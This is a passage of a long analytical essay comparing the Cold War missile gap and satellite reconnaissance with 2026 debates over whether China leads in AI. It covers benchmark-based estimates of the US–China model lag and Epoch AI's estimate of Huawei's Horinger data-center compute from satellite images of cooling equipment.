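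Two years later Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, compared McNamara's successive justifications in a note published by the Office of the Historian. In 1961 McNamara stressed attacks on Soviet forces, in 1962 limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 "assured destruction", the ability to destroy Soviet society after absorbing an attack. Over the same period, fixed Soviet missile targets in the plans fell from 925 to 550, while the planned American missile force stayed at around 2,000. Kaysen suspected that the American missile numbers were simply the fewest the services would accept.

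Kaysen also objected to the way McNamara's staff combined six pessimistic assumptions about matters such as Soviet defenses and the reliability of American missiles. Even if each bad outcome were as likely as the expected one, the chance of all six together would be one-half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64. This calculation treats the six as independent. A Soviet government determined enough to build more missiles might well build better defenses too, which would raise the figure. But Kaysen had been generous in giving each worst case even odds, so all six together were still quite unlikely.

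In his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), budget director Kermit Gordon compared the Minuteman program with McNamara's standard for assured destruction, which was killing 30% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. By McNamara's own figures for 1969, American bombers, submarines and older missiles would kill 50% of the population and destroy 57% of industry under expected conditions, without any Minutemen. Under pessimistic conditions, the force with 950 Minutemen would kill 29% and destroy 50%, almost exactly the standard. Gordon proposed only to slow the program down. McNamara had already turned the Budget Bureau down at a meeting on 27 November, according to *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* (Keeny, 1963).

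Maj. Smith was among the officials who thought it too early to reduce military pressure on Moscow without a political agreement. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, he argued that the Soviets would be more willing to sign one if they needed it to save money. He also warned that, in an election year, allies and voters might see the budget as a cutback. By then the Minuteman goal had risen to 1,300 and fallen back to 1,200. It settled at 1,000, although by 1966 McNamara was planning to put multiple warheads on 400 of the missiles.

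### Did exposure lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Soviet plan called for 40 launchers, 24 for medium-range missiles and 16 for intermediate-range ones. The CIA later counted about 38 intercontinental launchers in the Soviet Union that summer, so the Cuban bases would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers that could reach the United States. The bases would also have used missiles the Soviets had plenty of. By October 1963 American intelligence had identified about 675 launch positions in the Soviet Union for these two types, nearly all of them aimed at Europe and Asia.

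In *To Move a Nation* (1967), Roger Hilsman, the State Department intelligence chief who had dissented in June 1961, linked Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba to Gilpatric's speech. In Hilsman's account, Khrushchev had used boasts to make up for a shortage of missiles. He had known all along that the Americans were ahead, but the boasts became useless once the Americans knew it too. His intercontinental missile program was slow and troubled, so the quickest remedy was to move shorter-range missiles closer to the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who helped draft the speech, came to share this view. In an excerpt from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, posted online as *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022), he accepts some of the blame for "greasing the skids" toward the crisis.

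Historians have raised several objections. Khrushchev said in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from another American invasion, though he added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), gave Khrushchev's fear of losing Cuba much more weight than Hilsman had. Khrushchev also resented the Jupiter missiles that the United States was installing in Turkey, and he still hoped to get his way in Berlin. Seven months also passed between the speech and the decision, and the speech was not the first warning, since McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap.

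Defending Cuba explains why Khrushchev chose the island better than it explains why he chose missiles that could reach Washington, since Soviet troops there might have been enough to deter an invasion. The missile balance probably did play a part, then, but it is harder to say how much it mattered that the United States had exposed that balance. Had Gilpatric stayed silent, Khrushchev would still have faced hundreds of Minutemen by 1964 with few missiles of his own. The exposure also came from a speech that the administration could have chosen not to give, rather than from the satellites. Gilpatric said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had regarded the Cuban missiles as an important tactical step that would complicate American dealings with NATO and over Berlin, rather than as a major strategic move.

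### The build-up that forecasters underestimated

The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63, October 18* (1963) put the Soviet force on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120 operational launchers at field sites, and probably another 15 at the Tyuratam test range. The intelligence agencies had identified 18 launch complexes, all begun before December 1961, so the Soviets had planned most of this growth before they could have reacted to Gilpatric or to the Minuteman decision. They had also interrupted construction in the summer and fall of 1962, apparently for technical reasons. The agencies judged that Moscow was not trying to match American numbers and had long been willing to accept a small, vulnerable force. They forecast 400 to 700 launchers for mid-1969.

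According to *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David, 2016), the Soviets had 896 ICBM launchers by late 1968. U.S. intelligence agencies had foreseen a new, smaller missile in silos, and the high end of their forecast allowed for more than 200 launchers for it, but the Soviets built 520 for the SS-11 alone. Corona had followed the new silos since early 1964, so the United States knew about the build-up as it happened. In 1963, however, it had not known about decisions that the Soviet government was still making or had kept secret. Moscow approved development of the large SS-9 in April 1962 and of the SS-11 in March 1963. The SS-11 approval came five months after Khrushchev had to take his missiles out of Cuba, which fits the idea that humiliation in the crisis drove the build-up, but the timing fits a response to Minuteman equally well.

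Albert Wohlstetter built a general argument from errors like this one in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (*Foreign Policy*, 1974). Those who explained the arms race as a cycle of action and reaction assumed that Americans exaggerated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles, which defense secretaries had published since 1962, with what the Soviets later deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top only nine times. He also noted that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling. He thought the two countries were rivals but were not driving each other into an escalating buildup.

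The 1963 forecast and the budgets both support him on the numbers. Smith's figures show planned spending on strategic offensive forces falling from $9.1 billion in fiscal 1962 to $5.3 billion in 1965. But this fall is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Taylor pointed out in his memorandum, a government buys a missile once and keeps it for years, so purchases can drop while the force grows.

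Wohlstetter's critics replied that he had begun his sample just after the missile gap and had counted the wrong things. Americans overestimated Soviet missile defenses more than Soviet missiles. The multiple warheads of the late 1960s were partly a hedge against a nationwide Soviet defense that never appeared. Satellites had photographed the sites of the SA-5, whose purpose analysts were disputing in 1966, but David notes that the agencies took years to decide it could not shoot down missiles. By then the American multiple-warhead program was well under way. Launchers were what analysts could count best from satellite photographs, so a test based mainly on launchers and bombers leaves out missile defense, where fear most influenced what the United States bought.

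### The rules of 1972

In May 1972 the two governments signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles and a treaty limiting missile defenses. The interim agreement froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. Both accords relied on satellites for verification. Earlier American proposals for arms control had often failed over inspection, because Moscow regarded foreign inspectors as spies. It had once regarded satellites in much the same way, and in 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations tried to outlaw reconnaissance from space. They dropped the demand the following year, when the Soviet Union had working reconnaissance satellites of its own.

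Under the 1972 rules, each side would verify compliance with its own national technical means, meaning satellite photography and signals intelligence. Neither would interfere with the other's, so shooting down or blinding a satellite engaged in verification would be a violation. Each also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. Neither had to change its existing construction or overhaul practices, so a roof over a shipyard could stay if it was already customary. Some proposals for an agreement on AI would copy these rules.

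Photographs could not settle every question, so the governments also created a Standing Consultative Commission in which each could ask the other for an explanation. The State Department described the commission's early cases to Congress in 1978. In 1973 the United States saw unfamiliar new silos at Soviet missile fields and asked whether they broke the freeze. The Soviets answered that the silos were for launch control, and the Americans accepted this after more observation. The Soviets complained about large shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during modernization work. The United States made the shelters smaller and later stopped using them.

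Washington gained more information from these rules than Moscow did, since the Soviets could already learn a good deal about American missiles from congressional hearings and the trade press. Washington also stopped a Soviet build-up in launchers that had overtaken its own. Moscow got recognition of its larger number of launchers, a tight limit on American missile defenses and no inspectors on its territory. Each side also gained some assurance that a sudden attempt by the other to hide things would be a warning.

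The freeze limited launchers because satellites could count them, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The two sides kept competing in warheads, which photographs could not show. By the end of 1973, David reports, the United States had deployed several hundred Minuteman IIIs with three independently aimed warheads each, and the Soviets were testing missiles that would also carry such warheads.

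### Team B and the missiles nobody could see

By the mid-1970s Americans argued less about how many launchers the Soviets had than about what the launchers were for. Critics of the official estimates, including members of the president's outside advisory board on intelligence, thought the agencies had been too complacent in the 1960s and still were. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence the agencies' analysts used. The best known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran defense official who had worked for McNamara.

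Pipes and his colleagues argued that the analysts relied too heavily on satellites and other technical sources, and inferred Soviet motives by assuming that Moscow thought as Washington did. In their view, Soviet writings and history showed a government that wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The criticism had some merit, because counting silos cannot establish a government's aims, and the analysts of 1963 had inferred too much restraint from a small missile force. But claims about aims can always be made more alarming, and photographs of missile fields cannot refute them.

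Team B knew that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without using sound, but it had no evidence that they had deployed such a system. It suggested that they might already have deployed one without American intelligence noticing. Heavy spending is a fair reason to start with a higher suspicion, but that suspicion shouldn't rise because a search finds nothing, however little the search covered.

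The panel also thought the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's "Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment" (1993). The official estimates had grown more pessimistic too, reversing the pattern of low forecasts soon after Wohlstetter described it. When the CIA reviewed its forecasts from 1974 to 1986, it found that nearly all of them had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their forces.

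### How far satellites restrained the competition

Satellites restrained the United States mainly by helping it reject the largest buildups it considered. McNamara could refuse the Air Force's request for 2,600 Minutemen partly because he expected to have warning if the Soviets built a larger force. The United States then stayed at 1,054 intercontinental missiles while the Soviets passed it, which would have been much harder to defend in Congress if nobody knew how many the Soviets had. However, the Americans were adding warheads at the time, and McNamara had already calculated that more missiles would achieve little. It is much harder to show that satellites led the United States to cut a program it had already adopted, and the lower 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles did not lead to such a cut.

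There is less evidence that better American information restrained the Soviets. They built missiles slowly while the United States was building fast, then sped up after it had settled on a ceiling, much as Harold Brown later observed. But they did accept a freeze in 1972, and without satellites the United States would probably have insisted on inspectors and got no agreement.

Satellite photographs also fed the competition, because they showed where launchers were as well as how many there were. McNamara preferred missiles to bombers partly because most Soviet targets were "soft, fixed, and of known location". According to The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy in July 1961 on plans for a preemptive strike, and some in the Air Force and CIA apparently saw a coming period of outright missile superiority. McNamara rejected that course within weeks, and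 by 1963 senior officials agreed that it was futile, but the Soviets could not rely on that. In October 1963 more than 80% of their operational launchers stood in the open, and by late 1968 about 84% were in silos. They would probably have dug silos anyway, as the Americans had, and Kaysen thought a smaller Minuteman force would have given them just as much reason to. The silos made the Soviet force harder to destroy, and the Americans could still count them by satellite.

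## Fears of a Chinese lead in AI and the comparison with the missile gap

The missile gap was a mistaken estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and satellite photographs corrected it. Observation could correct American fears about Chinese AI in the same way only if those fears are also mistaken. Americans have made three different claims, often in the same speech: that China is already ahead, that it will soon catch up, and that it has a large and partly hidden program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can.

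### From the 2017 plan to a call for a Manhattan Project

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In his November 2024 Obsolete article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that the plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan, about $190 billion, for the size of China's AI industry in 2030. A commercial forecast put the American market that year at $224 billion. The target looks like ordinary industrial policy, and the plan is better evidence of Beijing's goals than of its capabilities.

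Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in 2026, traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The claim that China has a secret program is just as old. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

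Other claims rested on regulation or spending. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and proposed a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

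Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University center, concluded that reports of China's advantages in AI development and data were greatly exaggerated. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, particularly disputed the idea that a large population and loose privacy rules gave China an edge, because data collected for one purpose is often useless for another. Matheny also sat on Schmidt's commission, and Transformer names him among the people behind the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. He evidently thought the United States could have good reason to slow China down even if it was ahead.

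Some of the evidence had little to do with AI. In August 2024, the Air Force Times article *When it comes to military AI, there is no second place* included the claim that China was "already ahead" in many respects. The supporting facts were that China's navy had outgrown the American one and that China could build far more ships.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too. Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found technical errors,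 such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

The commissioners had every reason to print good evidence of a Chinese crash program, but they could not have printed secrets, so the lack of such evidence in their report only partly counts against the program's existence. If a reader starts by giving the program a 50% chance of existing, and thinks that evidence of a real program would have had a 50% chance of reaching the report, the formula for search coverage lowers the chance that it exists to one in three. That is a real change, but it would not reassure anyone who plans for unlikely dangers.

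A year later, the top recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had changed to a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In March 2026, the commission's *Two Loops* argued that China's freely available models and its factories strengthen each other. It said that cheap models spread through factories and logistics networks, where their use produces data that American laboratories would find hard to copy, even if they stay ahead on tests.

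### "America's lead is gone"

By 2026, people who thought China had caught up had much better evidence in the models themselves. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large model. Anyone would soon be able to download its weights, the numbers that define it. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the commanding American lead was gone. Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader ranking, it finished ahead of a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

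Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he thought Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months.

Moonshot's own figures were more modest. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks published by the company. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so this is probably close to the most favorable comparison available.

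Government testers then looked at skills that matter more to a defense ministry. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American AI testing institutes had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. A second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. These results are preliminary and cover a small number of tasks, but the differences are large. A model that is weeks behind at building web pages can apparently be much further behind at breaking into computers.

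### How long the lag is

Testers measure the lag in two ways, which can give very different impressions of the same facts. They can count the months since an American model first reached the best current Chinese score, or calculate the percentage gap between the two countries' best scores on the same day.

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on this index, 6% below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was at least seven and a half months behind. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the 6% would become 17%, but the order of the models and the lag in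 months would stay the same.

Estimates of the lead in months also have a margin of error. The best American score rose by about seven points in the seven months between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, or roughly one point a month. Epoch AI's uncertainty about DeepSeek-V3.2's score is about three points either way, which is equivalent to about three months. Estimates of five and eight months may therefore be consistent with each other.

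The table lists estimates from 2026, along with Epoch AI's longer series. The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), ran a suite of benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* summarizes an analysis by CAISI's British counterpart, which estimated the lag of open models (those anyone can download). Among the percentages, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the report's figure. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a measure by Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is from Chinese state media. The latest estimate is from Ahmed's *Beijing’s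 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which links a possible widening of the gap to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's outputs.

| Date | Source | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
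| By July 2026 | UK institute, in The Decoder | Open models of any country | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months |
| April 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Top models | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg, in ChinaTechNews.com | Top models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Top models | About 3% |

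The percentages clearly come from different scales, because as one series they would show the gap more than tripling between April and May. The estimates in months are more consistent, and most of those from 2026 fall between four and nine. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this suggests the gap has narrowed somewhat, though CAISI's estimate of eight months for a model from the same spring suggests the opposite. Even people who want a tougher policy accept a lag of this size. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, quoted in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, put it at about seven months while detailing how Chinese companies take American technology.

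Nearly all of this evidence contradicts the claim that China is ahead in AI models in general, but it also suggests that China is only months behind.

### Why some see another missile gap

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had set up both of the Pentagon's main AI organizations, was probably the person best placed to warn about exaggeration. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, told senators that he firmly rejected any idea that the United States had lost the AI race. From his own experience, he thought the Chinese military was having the same trouble as the Pentagon in putting AI to wide use. He warned that exaggerated claims and uncertainty about what other countries' militaries had really achieved were feeding a "dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". This is close to Jervis's account of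 how two states can alarm each other unintentionally.

Shanahan's remedy was much like that of the Cold War agencies. He wanted the intelligence community to keep a constantly updated comparison of the two countries' AI, covering chips, funding and the way each military was reorganizing to use it. He also wanted talks with Beijing, but he asked for substantially more military spending on AI and said the United States could not risk slowing down. In CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview, he was still challenging the talk of an arms race.

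*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, explicitly compares fears of an AI gap with the missile gap of the 1950s. It borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly matches the danger a state faces. Its examples include the missile gap and the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb, which drove many scientists to join the Manhattan Project. Germany had decided against a crash program in June 1942. The article contrasts the "frothier" warnings of an AI gap with American and allied dominance in semiconductors, leading research and talent. It also cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who pointed out that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so lure others into pursuing abilities nobody has.

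Altman's 2017 claim and Helberg's 2024 claim seem closer to the fear of a Nazi bomb than to the missile gap. Those who feared a Nazi bomb suspected a project they could not see, run by a government capable of starting one. The Bulletin article accepts that the scientists were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little intelligence they had. They would have needed evidence about a decision in Berlin, which photographs of factories were unlikely to provide.

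Lovely drew the same parallel with 1960 and noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had begun talking about a "compute gap". Some of those who warned of a Chinese lead had something to gain, as the Air Force had in 1960. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and OpenAI used competition with China to argue for data centers, government purchases and looser copyright rules. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it wants to sell chips in China, and it calls the export controls misguided. As with the Army and Navy's low missile estimates, a motive is a reason to check a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

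The skeptics' best evidence is Chinese policy. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, said Beijing's goal was to spread AI through industry, health care and government, not to reach AGI. According to Transformer, the government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do talk of reaching AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

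### Where the comparison breaks down

The American projections behind the missile gap were dozens of times too high, and the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union. An American who believes in 2026 that China has caught up in AI is overrating it by perhaps half a year. Better information could still correct that belief, but the correction would be much smaller than the one in September 1961, because most of the Chinese capability that Americans fear is real. The reassurance of 2022 about Chinese AI also looks less convincing now.

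A closer Cold War parallel may be the years after 1963, when the Soviets really were building missiles and American forecasts were too low. Anyone who had concluded from the missile gap that alarm was foolish would have been wrong then.

The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that a lead of several months is close to meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official it quotes, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use fastest. If so, a gap of a few months would matter little militarily whichever country was ahead, and much of the alarm and relief over Kimi K3 was misplaced.

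The fear is also largely about the future. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, and in the darker one Chinese companies catch up with the American frontier and even overtake it because Washington failed to close loopholes in China's access to compute. Testing today's models cannot refute this. The missile gap was also a fear about the future, but launch complexes took so long to build that satellites had time to find them. There is less time for warning when a rival in AI trails by seven months.

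In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) write that American leaders could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. Nobody can know the course of AI with certainty, they write, and steps that look unnecessary today may seem obvious later. They argue that governments should therefore prepare now for crises that could arrive within the decade, whether or not they expect AI to progress quickly.

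Contingency planning of this kind is easier to defend than the worst-case planning of the 1960s, because a plan costs little if the crisis never comes, whereas the Minuteman missiles cost billions whether or not the Soviets built the force the missiles were meant to hedge against. But Chorev and Predd also want steps to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", and those can be expensive and visible to Beijing. Once a government starts spending on such steps, it needs some version of McNamara's cutoff to decide which bad cases are too unlikely to pay for, and evidence about China becomes valuable again.

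### What could answer each fear

Anyone who wants to know whether China is ahead can test its models. Open models can be downloaded and tested directly, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not test-fire a Soviet missile. Independent tests also address most of Cummings's worry about fakery, since testers can see for themselves whether a model completes the network attack. The main weakness is that companies can train for well-known benchmarks, so testers need some tasks that no developer has seen.

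Observers can judge whether China will soon catch up by repeating the same tests and tracking how the lag changes. They would also want to know why it changed. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on an industrial scale, and smugglers have brought restricted Nvidia chips into China. A company that depends on copying can get close to the leader but will find it harder to move ahead, while one with a growing stock of chips might overtake it. For Anthropic's 2028 scenario, the important facts are how many chips China imports, how many it makes and where it installs them, all of which observers can try to establish.

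The fear of a hidden program covers two possibilities. One is a secret site, a huge data center built for a state AGI project. Such a project would have to gather chips, electricity and researchers in one effort, but Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize compute. Travelers' reports agree, though their value as evidence is uncertain. In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the writer Gwern relayed the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions from meetings in China in 2024. Hsu, a longtime believer in Chinese technology, had found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little official interest in one. His impressions predate DeepSeek's success in January 2025, so they may be out of date.

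The other possibility is a secret model in an ordinary building. Carlos Perez, a security researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief, says China runs models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public tests suggest. American laboratories also have newer systems in development. From the air, a data center training a secret model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Counting all of China's large data centers would not identify the secret model, but it would put an upper limit on the compute available to train one.

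## Huawei's Horinger data center and the estimate of compute from orbit

In November 2026, two researchers at Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), the closest equivalent AI has had so far to a count of Soviet missiles. They used satellite photographs to estimate that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, was running about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute at its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 14 times as much.

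Chips are not visible from orbit, so Cottier and Bye estimated the data center's compute indirectly. They counted the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They then estimated which chips were using that electricity and how much compute those chips supplied. The power estimate is based mainly on what is visible in the images, while the conversion from power to compute is based mostly on what Huawei was selling at the time.

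### Counting the coolers

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A large AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling machines usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Some are cooling towers, which evaporate water and have a few large fans. Others are air-cooled chillers, which are boxes with many small fans. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the group often has little information about a site's power besides its cooling equipment, and that it can estimate compute and cost from the power.

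Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI's *Methodology* turns this into a formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from lights and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The building's permit lists how much water the towers can handle, which standard conversions put at about 212 MW of cooling.

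The Horinger campus has three zones full of nearly identical three-story buildings. An analyst who counted only buildings would have badly overestimated its capacity, much as the Air Force overestimated Soviet bombers from the size of a factory floor. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the building next to it had no visible cooling at all. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably held no powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. That left four apparently finished buildings with densely packed coolers, two in the West zone and two in the South. Their combined IT power capacity was 286 MW, according to the model.

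To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of these buildings by about 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. This lowers the figure from 286 MW to 216 MW.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, uses clues in satellite photographs to tell which buildings were running and to date each one. One photograph shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored ghost images surround some of the fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a fan leaves these ghosts only when it is spinning. The table shows what each building added to the total.

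| Building | Running since | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | Expected December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 |

The three running buildings total 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly half of that is in Building 5, which Epoch AI judged operational because it looked finished and had moving fans in August. But fans can run while a building is still being filled with servers, and if Building 5 was only half full, the estimate would fall to about 61,000 H100-equivalents.

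### Working out the chips

To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server, the networking and other equipment:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

At Horinger this works out at about 1.5 kW per chip. The formula depends on which chip is used, and Cottier and Bye had no list of what was in each building. Huawei's own documents indicate only that the campus has "hypernode" servers, built mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye therefore assumed that Huawei filled each building with whatever AI chips it had been selling four months before the building started up. Under that assumption, the first building has a mixture of Ascend 910C chips and the older 910B, and the later ones have only the 910C. The total is about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the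 910B.

Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100. So 105,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to roughly 81,000. Cottier and Bye checked the plausibility of this figure against Huawei's sales. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them.

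The choice of chip matters a great deal, as Epoch AI's figures for other sites show. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia whose chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a site in Hebei province that Epoch AI thinks uses the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The figures for Huawei's other large site, at Wuhu, come from Epoch AI's log of revisions, *AI data centers updates*. Those for the American site come from its *Colossus 2*.

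| Site | Chips Epoch AI assumes | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (August 2026) | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Several Ascend types and Nvidia H20 | 197 MW | 53,000 | 269 |
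| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 189 |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power as Horinger but 14 times as much compute, because its chips provide about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt. Zhangbei has almost exactly the same power as Horinger but well under half the compute. Comparing American and Chinese data centers by power alone would therefore overrate the Chinese ones.

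The last column also shows how quickly an estimate can change when the assumptions about chips change. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its figure for Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because it had decided that the site held far fewer 910C chips than it had thought, and many H20s. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed. An earlier Epoch AI table had put Zhangbei at about 130,000 in January 2026, four times the later figure. Errors this large are not obvious from the photographs because the coolers look the same whichever chips they cool.

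### How wrong the estimate could be

Cottier and Bye think there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom. For a planner who prepares for the worst, the important comparison is between the top and the best guess, and the top is about 1.7 times as high.

The estimate is still precise enough to show that Horinger has much less compute than Colossus 2. The best guess for Horinger is 7% of Colossus 2's 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and the interval runs from 3% to just under 13%. By late November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000, about 18 times the best guess for Horinger and more than ten times the top of the interval.

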